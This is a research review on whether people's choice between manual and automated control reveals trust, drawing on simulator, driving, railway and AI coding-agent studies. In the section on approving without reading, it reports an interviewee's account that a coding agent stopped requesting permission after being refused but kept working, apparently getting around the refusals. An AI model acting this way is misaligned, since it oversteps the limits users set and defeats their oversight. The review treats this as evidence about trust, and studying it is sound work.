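In the experiment, people flew a simulated scout helicopter over a partly forested area for 30 minutes, looking for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions. Kirlik analysed the five people who did both jobs alone. They could fly the scout by joystick or mark a destination on a map and let the autopilot take it there. The autopilot avoided trees, but it flew at no more than 75 per cent of the scout's top speed and used more fuel. When nobody was flying, the scout coasted to a stop and hovered safely.

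The experimenters expected people to engage the autopilot before typing and take over again afterwards, but nobody did. Two people used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot when typing.

Kirlik looked for an explanation in the time it took to switch. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while most typing took only 5 to 15 seconds. Some commands were also urgent, and delaying them could mean losing a helicopter for the rest of the session.

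Kirlik used a Markov decision process to work out what people should have done. This kind of model describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each state and the payoffs. His model had four states, because the scout could be in manual or automatic control and the pilot might or might not have a command to type. The autopilot earned 1 unit per second whether or not the pilot was typing. Manual control earned more or less than that, depending on the pilot's skill, but nothing during typing. If the pilot engaged the autopilot before typing an urgent command, each second of delay incurred a penalty. An algorithm then found the strategy with the highest average earnings.

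Kirlik assumed that typing took 10 seconds on average, that 40 seconds passed between commands, and that disengaging the autopilot took 1 second. For a pilot who flies 40 per cent better than the autopilot, these assumptions give the following average earnings per second:

| Time to engage | Penalty per second of delay | Autopilot only while typing | Always manual | Always autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
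| 1 second | 0 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 8 seconds | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1 second | 5 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 8 seconds | 5 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Kirlik estimated that engaging the real autopilot took about 8 seconds. If delays were penalized, the strategy the designers intended was by far the worst of the three. In each 59-second cycle, the pilot would lose 40 units while engaging the autopilot, earn 10 while typing and earn 56 while flying by hand, for a net gain of 26 units.

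Which of the other two strategies is better depends on the pilot's skill. A pilot who always flies by hand earns nothing during the fifth of her time she spends typing, so she has to be more than 25 per cent better than the autopilot to compensate. When the autopilot is slow to engage and delays greatly reduce earnings, someone 20 per cent better than the autopilot should leave it on throughout, and someone 30 per cent better should never use it. Their recorded use of the autopilot would be 100 and 0 per cent, although they differ only slightly in skill and may have the same opinion of it.

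Kirlik concludes that the three people who stuck to one mode may have been acting appropriately. The two who used both modes seemed to switch to manual control when they had to steer precisely, such as when picking up cargo, because the map cursor was too coarse to mark the exact spot. This also fits the model, since manual control was clearly better at those moments.

The comparison with behaviour is loose, however, because Kirlik couldn't measure the penalty for delay precisely and did not check whether each person had picked the better mode for their own skill. Almost any consistent use of one mode would fit the model under some assumptions. But the model shows that people can have good reasons to leave a sound autopilot off. Kirlik cites a 1985 flight simulation by Berg and Sheridan in which people avoided an autopilot because engaging it wasn't worth the time and effort.

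### Paying to stay in control

The discussion so far assumes that the operator cares only about results. If she also values being in control, she may turn down a machine that would earn her more. Economists call the money that people give up in this way a control premium.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured the wish for control in an experiment without machines. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of who was more likely to be right, they should have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of the expected earnings.

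In Owens, Grossman and Fackler's working paper (2012), participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer. They then chose between pairs of bets worth 20 dollars each, with their estimates on the screen. The average premium was between 0.62 and 1.19 dollars per choice, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

The working paper also gives a reason for caution about the published percentages. Its participants who had stated their estimates bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of choices, only about 4 points more than their estimates implied. The figure of 64.9 per cent comes from a separate group of 22 people who never stated estimates. If the published comparison also combines two groups, some of the published gap may come from differences in what the groups believed. However, Owens and his co-authors suspect that seeing the estimates discouraged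 people from choosing against them, which would make the 4-point gap too small.

Most people did not give up expected earnings for control. Of the 69 participants who followed a consistent rule, 45 never clearly went against their own estimates, 18 gave up expected earnings to bet on themselves, and 6 did so to bet on their partner. In an experiment on mode choice, these differences would look like differences in trust or be included in the bias term of Lee and Moray's equation.

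In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) tested delegation to a machine. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two shapes. In one part of the experiment, the right shape won them 10 pounds, and in another it saved them from losing 10 pounds. The outcomes were random, so everybody was right half the time. After 120 trials, participants could hand each choice to an "artificial advisor", which the researchers truthfully described as a computer algorithm. The screen showed the advisor's success rate and fee, which both changed from trial to trial.

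Delegating was the better option on half of the trials, but participants delegated on only about 29 per cent. They kept the choice on nearly half of the trials where they should have delegated, and delegated on only about 5 per cent of those where they should have kept it. These decisions cost them about 70 pence per trial on average.

Overconfidence explains only part of the reluctance to delegate. Participants thought they were right 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for that belief, the researchers estimated that an advisor had to be worth 2.50 pounds more than the participant's own choice for the average participant to be as likely to delegate as not. When participants stood to lose money, the figure was 3.53 pounds.

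The true premium may be even larger, because the researchers' calculations deduct the fee every time, although they report that participants paid it only when the advisor was right. An advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time and charges 5 pounds is worth 4 pounds by their calculation, but 4.50 pounds under the rule they report.

A more serious problem is that distrust could produce the same result. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants to estimate their own accuracy, but assumed that they believed the advisors' stated success rates. A participant who had just spent 120 trials failing to find a pattern had good reason to doubt that an algorithm could be right 90 per cent of the time. If she thought a free advisor with a stated rate of 80 per cent was right only 55 per cent of the time, she would keep the choice even if she placed no value on control.

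The researchers also argue that participants knew they were losing money, which would make their wrong decisions intent errors. Participants estimated fairly accurately how often they had made the better decision about delegating. But they could have known that they got about a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing which ones.

### Is it about machines?

If people keep a task because they want to decide for themselves, they should be reluctant to delegate it to a person as well as to a machine. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tested this in two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents outperformed them, and were more willing to delegate to the AI than to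 the human.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent aversion to algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. Their results are good evidence against a special distrust of machines, at least in these tasks, but weaker evidence for a wish for control, because participants may have doubted that either agent would do better than they would.

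People also use algorithms more when they can overrule them. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants competed by setting prices. Some could hand the decision over completely, while others could adjust the algorithm's recommendation. Delegation rates ranged from 45 to 86 per cent and were significantly higher when participants could override the algorithm.

People could have wanted the override because they like to be in control or because they expected the algorithm to make mistakes. The evidence is clearer when people can change very little. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people refused to use an algorithm that forecast far better than they did unless they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A small adjustment offers little protection against a bad forecast, so distrust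 doesn't explain well why the option mattered so much. People may have only needed to feel that the result was partly their own work.

Some people are willing to delegate. A study co-authored by Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, summarised in *trust in interactions with ai systems*, let people choose between lotteries themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. Most were happy from the start to use an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value, but clearly fewer delegated to one designed to predict what they would have chosen. A general wish for control should have worked against both algorithms, so people evidently also cared about what the algorithm was designed to do.

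### Responsibility, blame and enjoyment

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value a choice more when they enjoy making it or want to be responsible for the outcome. When people find a choice unpleasant or don't want that responsibility, they may value delegation itself. The experiment with the shapes didn't vary either condition, so this is a conjecture, but it fits other research, such as several studies cited by Owens and his co-authors in which people used an intermediary to shift the blame for a harmful decision.

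The dairy operator's choice may therefore depend on whom her manager blames for spoiled milk. If the manager holds her responsible in either mode, she may prefer manual control, so that the mistakes she is blamed for are her own. If the manager blames the controller's supplier whenever the controller was on, the operator has a reason to leave it on even if she expects it to do worse than she would. Two dairies with identical controllers could have quite different logs because they assign blame differently.

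Even weak motives can determine the choice. Suppose the controller costs nothing to use and the operator thinks it would succeed 85 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for herself. If success earns a reward of 10, automatic control is worth only 0.5 more than manual. If enjoyment or pride makes running the pump herself worth an extra 0.6 to her, she will keep manual control.

### What people would like AI agents to do

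Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about handing everyday tasks to AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Average ratings ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel.

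Trust was closely related to these preferences. After the researchers took the other answers into account, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. Each additional point of expected savings was associated with 0.07 points more, and each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling with 0.08 points less, so even the greatest possible difference in worry would not offset a one-point difference in trust.

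The survey probably overstates how much trust matters when people actually choose. Respondents rated their trust and their wish to delegate in the same questionnaire, about the same imagined task, so anyone who liked the general idea could rate both highly. They also stated their preferences without having to set up an agent, check its work or put up with its mistakes, and Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once people do these things.

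Trust seems to play a more limited role in willingness to pay. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for the service. Among those who would pay, expected savings predicted how much, but trust did not. These amounts were also hypothetical.

Respondents also described how they would want the AI to work. They asked for help or collaboration in about two thirds of the usable answers and for the AI to carry out the task itself in nearly half, and some asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. Respondents explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8 per cent of the answers, although other respondents may have taken this for granted.

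In an experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), people used an AI and also stated which kind they preferred. The 243 participants traded coloured chips for money in groups of three, over three games. In one game, an AI "Advisor" recommended moves, which they could change or ignore. In another, a "Coach" commented on the moves they had planned. In the third, they could let a "Delegate" make a move for them, but they could not veto it. They could also play any turn without the AI.

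Afterwards, 44 per cent preferred the Advisor and 19 per cent the Delegate. One participant who chose the Advisor liked having "full control". Yet only the Delegate seemed to improve the groups' results, and that gain was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Participants may not have knowingly given up money for control, because the researchers deliberately did not tell them that the AI played better than people.

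The difference was much smaller in actual use. When the Advisor was available, 72 per cent of participants used it for at least one proposal, compared with 65 per cent for the Delegate. Participants stated their preference among all the versions, but during a game they could choose only between one version and playing unaided. Many who would have preferred an advisor were still willing to let the AI move for them when the alternative was playing alone.

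## What does the choice reveal in everyday use?

Most experiments on mode choice last a few hours at most, and the researchers decide when people can choose and what the penalty is for a wrong choice. In everyday use, employers and manufacturers decide much of this, and people may have worked with the same machine for years. Researchers have studied such choices among railway signallers, drivers and programmers who use AI agents.

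### Signallers who leave the automation on

On parts of the UK rail network, a system called Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller is still responsible for running trains in the right order with as little delay as possible. He can switch ARS off, stop it from acting on one section of track, or set a route himself before ARS does. ARS doesn't indicate which route it will set next, so he has to predict it from experience.

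In a study published in 2018, researchers from Trinity College Dublin and the University of Nottingham observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All 21 were men who had used ARS for at least five years. In 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, an observer recorded every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring the screens, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale, including "I trust ARS".

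The signaller used ARS in 23 of the 24 sessions, although the signallers' trust in it was neutral overall and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. Someone who recorded only whether ARS was on would have found almost no differences between them, and might have concluded that they all trusted it. Most also thought ARS was less competent than they were. If they had chosen by comparing their trust with their self-confidence, as Lee and Moray's operators did, many would have worked by hand. They probably left ARS on because it handled routine trains and they could overrule it whenever they liked. Earlier research had found that signallers rarely switch ARS off except in extreme disruption, but often step in briefly.

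The share of time signallers spent intervening was more informative. It averaged 9 per cent but ranged from 1 to 19 per cent across sessions. The researchers compared each signaller with the other two they had observed at the same workstation at the same time of day, when the traffic should have been almost identical. After they excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with significant disruption, 19 signallers remained. The eight who intervened least agreed more strongly that they trusted ARS than the five who intervened most. They also felt they understood it better and found it less unpredictable.

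Comparing signallers at the same workstation was important because the work differed so much between workstations. In a comparison across workstations, a difference in the work could easily have looked like a difference in trust. The researchers had picked one of the four centres because its signallers reportedly used ARS a lot, yet its two workstations had the lowest and the highest average intervention of all eight, at 4 and 13 per cent.

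The link between trust and intervention is still uncertain. The two groups differed on 7 of the 19 statements, and we would expect about one difference by chance if the statements were independent. However, none of the seven would remain significant after a strict correction for 19 comparisons. One signaller also intervened much more in one session than in another at the same workstation, although trains were running smoothly both times. The researchers couldn't explain this difference, which suggests that 90 minutes may be too short to tell who generally intervenes a lot.

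In Muir and Moray's experiments, trust depended mainly on how competent operators thought the automation was. But signallers who intervened a lot rated the competence of ARS no differently from those who intervened little. The researchers suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems. However, the signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it did in disrupted ones. Because their ratings hardly varied, they can't explain why some signallers intervened more, even if competence matters a great deal to all of them.

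The researchers counted interventions as disuse of ARS, but the observer recorded only what signallers did, not their reasons or whether the trains ran better as a result. A signaller who knows that ARS handles a certain junction badly when trains are late may prevent a delay by setting the route himself. Another may think ARS usually sets routes well, but step in because he can't tell what it is about to do.

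### When drivers take over

Drivers can also step in briefly without giving up on the automation. *Trust and Distrust of Automated Parking in a Tesla Model X* (Tenhundfeld, de Visser and colleagues, 2020) extended research on such interventions to a real car that could park itself. *Trust in Automated Parking Systems* (de Visser, Phillips and colleagues), by several of the same researchers, then compared automatic and manual parking in the same model. People trusted the car more to park parallel to the kerb than at a right angle to it. In a separate survey, owners of cars with automatic parking also said they used it more for parallel parking.

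Owners' use of automatic parking matched their trust in it here, but it also matched how useful the feature was, because the car was less efficient than human drivers at parking at a right angle. An owner who is sure the car won't hit anything may still park it herself if she can do it faster.

Many cars can steer and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises (Level 2 automation). For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent such cars to 30 commuters who had never used one, and filmed them for six to eight weeks. The researchers analysed motorway driving on days when drivers could choose whether to use the automation. Drivers used it for 124 of 161 hours (77 per cent), with individuals ranging from 25 to 99 per cent of their time.

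Drivers used the automation less when traffic, bad weather or roadworks made driving harder. Someone with a congested route would therefore seem to trust the car less than someone with a clear one. The overall level of use is also hard to interpret, because the researchers asked drivers to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable. Drivers who wanted to be helpful may have used it more than they would have in their own cars.

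Drivers showed no reliable change over the weeks in how much they used the automation or how long they took to switch it back on. The cars also warned drivers who failed to keep a hand on the wheel or, in one model, their eyes on the road. Among drivers who received these warnings, they became more frequent over time. Cooper and colleagues suggest that drivers paid attention differently as they grew more comfortable with the automation. If so, their trust may have grown without affecting their choice of mode, though they may also have learned that they could safely wait for a warning before touching the wheel.

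The lack of change in use has other possible explanations. The drivers had already received training and an hour of practice on the road, so they may have got over their early doubts before the filming began. The number of drivers recorded also fell towards the end, to only 12 of the 30 in the eighth week.

On one randomly chosen day a week, Cooper and colleagues told the drivers not to use the automation. This made it possible to check whether the automation itself affected drivers. Drivers looked more tired when using it than when they had chosen to drive manually, but no more tired than on the days when they had to drive manually. The difference probably came from the conditions in which they chose each mode rather than from the automation itself, since heavy traffic both discourages people from using automation and keeps them alert.

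### Planned turns and late braking

The largest of these field studies, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), examines takeovers, the moments when drivers switch the automation off. It collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, then excluded those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop somewhere the system couldn't handle, such as at a red light, and those in which the context was unclear. This left 6,206. A researcher who treated every takeover as a sign of distrust would therefore have been wrong, or at best guessing, in more than six cases out of ten.

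Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers take over when the car approaches another vehicle in a way that a human driver wouldn't. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which a driver had taken over and then followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. The model describes an approach by how fast the gap is closing relative to its size:

rate of approach = closing speed ÷ gap

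Suppose the car is 50 metres behind a lorry and closing at 5 metres a second, which is a rate of approach of 0.10 per second. If the model predicts that a human driver would have slowed to a closing speed of 4.5 metres a second over the same gap, the human rate would be 0.09. A difference of 0.01 was associated with about 20 per cent higher odds that the automation would be switched off in the next quarter of a second, after allowing for speed and for how urgent the situation was.

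This suggests that drivers respond to what the automation does, as well as to their own plans. But including the difference from human driving only slightly improved the researchers' predictions of takeovers. Given one moment just before a takeover and another with no takeover, their model correctly identified which was which 76.5 per cent of the time with this information and 75.6 per cent without it.

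It is also unclear whether distrust causes such takeovers. One driver may doubt that the car will brake in time, while another expects it to brake but dislikes how late it does so. The recordings contain video and vehicle data but no trust ratings to separate the two. Some takeovers were also a response to a possible fault at that moment. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. Even a driver who trusted the car greatly would have good reason to brake in such a case.

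Other research also suggests that drivers often take over for reasons besides danger. Gershon and colleagues studied mode changes on real roads in 2021. According to the summary in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), drivers often changed mode because the system's abilities did not match their expectations or preferences. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* asked drivers for their reasons, but warns that it could not tell whether they had identified them correctly. Its respondents were also volunteers and early adopters, who may take over for different reasons than other drivers.

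### More delegation and more interruptions

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in early 2026, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. Anthropic can observe how this choice of mode changes over hundreds of sessions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users let the agent run without approval more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the figures. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between user messages),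 compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic takes the gradual rise in automatic approval to suggest "a steady accumulation of trust". Interruptions also rose, though they should have fallen if trust were a single quantity that made people delegate more and intervene less. Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

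An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in trust:

| In every 100 turns | When she approves each action | When she lets the agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which she objects to something | 9 | 9 |
| Objections she makes by refusing a request | 4 | 0 |
| Objections she makes by interrupting | 5 | 9 |

The user objects to the agent's work equally often in both modes, so her opinion of it may not have changed. A researcher would conclude that her trust had grown if they looked only at automatic approval, and that it had fallen if they looked only at interruptions.

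People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with distrust. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's results, users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of cases). In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users set harder tasks, they may need to correct the agent more often even if they trust it just as much. Each turn may also last longer, giving them more time to interrupt.

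### Did the users change, or did different users remain?

The rise in automatic approval could have happened without any individual user changing their behaviour. People who find the agent useful and the approvals a nuisance may be more likely both to let it run and to keep using it. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always let the agent run and the other 80 always approve each action. If 15 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 20 of the 80 do, the share who let the agent run rises from 20 per cent to 43 per cent among those who remain. The rise in interruptions could have a similar cause if the people who stay are professional programmers who always interrupted more than others.

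Users with 750 sessions are unusual. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone would have needed to start about five a day, including weekends. The product may also have improved between their early and later sessions.

Anthropic can link each user's sessions, so it could check for selection by comparing how long-term users behave now with how they behaved in their first sessions. If they already let the agent run in 40 per cent of those early sessions, selection could explain the trend without any growth in trust.

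Even when individual users do change their behavior over time, the change could be a delayed response to the default setting. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the product to fit their preference for more independence as they became familiar with it. A programmer who never wanted to approve each action might take 50 sessions to find the right setting or get around to changing it. From her log, she would seem to have grown more trusting, although she had only changed a setting she never liked.

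### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed these requests. About half of the active users of the command-line version had created rules that allowed some commands in advance, so manual approval did not always mean approving every action.

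An approval rate of 97 per cent could come from people who trust the agent, from people who read each request and find nearly all of them harmless, or from people who click without reading. Anthropic suspects that many users click out of habit, and points out that they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This shows that users don't approve everything, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single request does. A careful programmer might reject one plan and then find nothing wrong with the commands needed to carry out its replacement.

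Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to give permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to give permission when the agent's access is clearly limited | 81.3% |
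| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| More likely to give permission when they trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

Trust matters to many of these people, but more of them mentioned limits on what the agent could do. An agent confined to a copy of a project can't do much harm, so a programmer may approve its requests without trusting it.

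Some respondents checked less because the agent had proved reliable, which is consistent with growing trust, but others did so because they were tired or in a hurry. One interviewee paid close attention to requests at first, but stopped caring once they all looked alike. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, would no longer read what the agent had written. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that designers shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. The evidence is self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more people had become careless than admitted it.

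Fewer refusals may also mean that the agent has stopped asking. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. A researcher counting refusals could have mistaken the drop for growing trust, even though the experience had left the interviewee uneasy.

### When the default changes

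From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual plans and on team plans started by default in a mode that does not ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make this mode the default in most of its other Claude apps for these customers.

A change like this can greatly affect a measure of trust. If 60 of every 100 users never touch the setting, the share who delegate rises by 60 percentage points, although none of these users made a choice. Researchers who compare usage before and after August 2026 will need to know who chose the mode and who kept the default. Some users who kept it will have noticed the change and approved of it, so keeping a default doesn't prove that a person has no opinion.

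The new mode also makes it less clear which machine people trust. A programmer who chooses it may have little trust in the coding agent but expect the automatic check to catch its mistakes. Like Chiou and colleagues' robot, the software can also switch modes on its own. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret these figures. It sells Claude Code, and its August post argues for a default that lets the agent work longer without stopping. The post also advertises that business customers who use the new mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic therefore has reason to describe approval requests as a burden and greater delegation as trust. No one else can observe so many users so closely, so outsiders have few ways to test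 its explanations against the data.

### Regretting a successful delegation

Someone can delegate a task, get a good result and still wish the agent had asked first. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

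| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out on all three ratings. Pochampally and colleagues think this was because the student couldn't take back an email once it had reached another person. They had expected the assignment check to involve the highest stakes, but students could verify the agent's answer before acting on it. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways. The email also had the lowest success rating, so poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust.

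Lower trust is less likely to explain all of the students' wish for the agent to ask first. Trust was 0.70 to 0.85 points lower for the email than for the other tasks, but the wish for approval was 1.80 to 2.25 points higher. People may not want anyone to send an email in their name before they have read it, however well it is written.

The researchers told students to use the agent for all five tasks, so the study can't show which tasks they would have chosen to delegate. But it does show why delegating can be a misleading sign of trust. One student had asked the agent to send the email once it was written, yet still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. From that instruction alone, the student would seem willing to let the agent act without a final check.

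## How can a study separate trust from the other causes?

In everyday use, a person's skill, workload and settings often change along with her trust, so a record of what she delegated rarely shows which of them affected her choice. An experimenter can change them one at a time. Suppose a researcher has built a simulation of the dairy plant and wants to know how much trust affects whether people leave the pump to its controller.

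### Before anyone chooses

The study should first require participants to run several batches in each mode, so that nobody avoids a mode just because it is unfamiliar. The researcher can also use these batches to measure each person's success rate in both modes. Half the participants should begin by hand and half with the controller, and everyone should do a short unrelated task before first choosing a mode. These precautions make it easier to detect whether people just keep the mode they used last.

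The researcher then asks participants how much they trust the controller, how confident they are in their own control, and how many of the next ten batches they expect would succeed in each mode. The last question measures the person and the machine on the same scale, unlike the ratings of trust and self-confidence. If participants answer before they choose a mode, that choice can't have affected their answers.

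The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 items, too many to repeat before every batch. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) cut it to three. Scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on an AI system, much as the full version did. People may not act on that intention, so researchers would still have to test how well the three items predict a switch between manual and automatic control.

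Asking the questions can also change the choice, because a participant who has just estimated her own success may compare herself with the machine more carefully than she otherwise would. Research on reminders suggests this is a real risk. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, had people choose between relying on memory for full pay and using reminders for less. Five training trials in which people predicted their own performance improved their later choices. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, training made people's confidence less biased but did not correct their excessive use of reminders.

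The researcher should therefore ask the questions of only a random half of the participants and compare how often the two groups choose automatic control. This requires a large sample. With 100 people in each group and about 50% choosing automatic control, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Changing one cause at a time

The researcher varies how reliable the controller is, how much other work the operator has and how much effort it takes to switch. With two levels of each, there are eight combinations, and the experiment should include them all. If the controller failed only when the operator was busy, an operator who left it on might still have trusted it or might have had no time to deal with the failure. Including every combination lets the researcher vary one factor while the other two stay the same, for example by comparing good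 and bad controllers in equally busy periods.

Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, varied how much people had to remember and how much physical effort it took to set a reminder. People set fewer reminders when it took more effort, whatever the memory load, but effort mattered most at intermediate loads. Switching costs plausibly work the same way. If almost everyone can run the pump by hand, or almost no one can, a small cost won't change many decisions. A researcher who tested the cost only at one of these extremes might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

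Even when a study varies load separately, load can still affect trust. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that people's reported trust in a robot changed more during high-load tasks than during low-load ones. The researcher therefore needs to compare both trust ratings and choices across loads. If extra work raises use of the automatic controller by 20 percentage points and the ratings stay the same, trust is an unlikely explanation. If the ratings rise too, the extra work may have increased use partly by increasing trust.

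A study should randomise the starting mode in every block. Suppose 70 per cent of people use the automatic controller when a block starts in automatic, but only 40 per cent do when it starts in manual. Because the starting mode was assigned at random, it must have caused the 30-point gap. Habit or the effort of switching could explain this effect. If the gap shrinks to 10 points when switching takes a single key press, effort probably caused most of it.

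Each person should also choose many times while the controller gets better and worse. Some people like being in charge, and others give high ratings to everything. These traits hardly change within an afternoon, so they can't explain why the same operator switches to manual whenever her trust rating falls.

Repeated choices are most useful if the researcher also records how each trial turned out. Yang and colleagues had 75 people identify pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid. People rated their trust after each of 40 trials. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the person's final answer was also wrong. When the aid was right, trust rose further if the person's first answer had been wrong. Yang and colleagues could find the effect of people's own success only because they recorded the first, unaided answer.

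Finally, the researcher should log how often people check the controller, since this can reveal doubts even when they don't switch modes. People check less when they are busy, so the researcher should compare checking only between periods with the same workload.

### What would it take to make her work by hand?

An experiment like this can show which causes affect the choice. To find out how much they are worth to a person, the researcher can pay her extra for manual work, offering different premiums on different batches in random order. The premium at which she works by hand half the time estimates her indifference point, the amount that makes her equally willing to take either mode.

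*Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) used a method of this kind to study reminders, and *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) explains it. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but have to remember to drag certain circles to a different side. They can rely on memory and earn 10 points for each of these circles they remember, or set reminders and earn a smaller number of points that changes from trial to trial. On some trials they have no choice, so the researchers can measure each person's accuracy with and without reminders.

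A person who wants to earn as much as possible should be indifferent when

points with reminders = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

Someone who remembers 55 per cent of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders should be indifferent between the two options when reminders earn her 5.5 points per circle. If she is indifferent at 4 points instead, she gives up 1.5 points per circle to have the reminders. Because the formula uses each person's own accuracy, the same choices can mean too many reminders for someone with a good memory and too few for someone with a poor one.

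Studies using this task have consistently found that people set more reminders than they should to maximise their earnings, and that the size of this bias is stable for each person. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* offers several possible reasons, including saving effort, getting steadier results and not wanting to look stupid. Misjudged ability also matters, since people who feel less confident set more reminders even when their memory is no worse, according to research summarised in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*.

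All the studies using this method that Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues review are about reminders, and nobody seems to have applied the full method to a switch between manual and automatic control. The closest study is Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment with an artificial advisor, which did not rule out distrust as an explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose a good batch of milk earns the operator 10. She says she expects the controller to succeed 85 per cent of the time and herself 80 per cent. The researcher estimates that automatic control is worth another 1 to her, because the time it frees for other work outweighs the trouble of engaging and checking it. She should then be indifferent when manual work pays a premium of

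10 × (0.85 − 0.80) + 1 = 1.5

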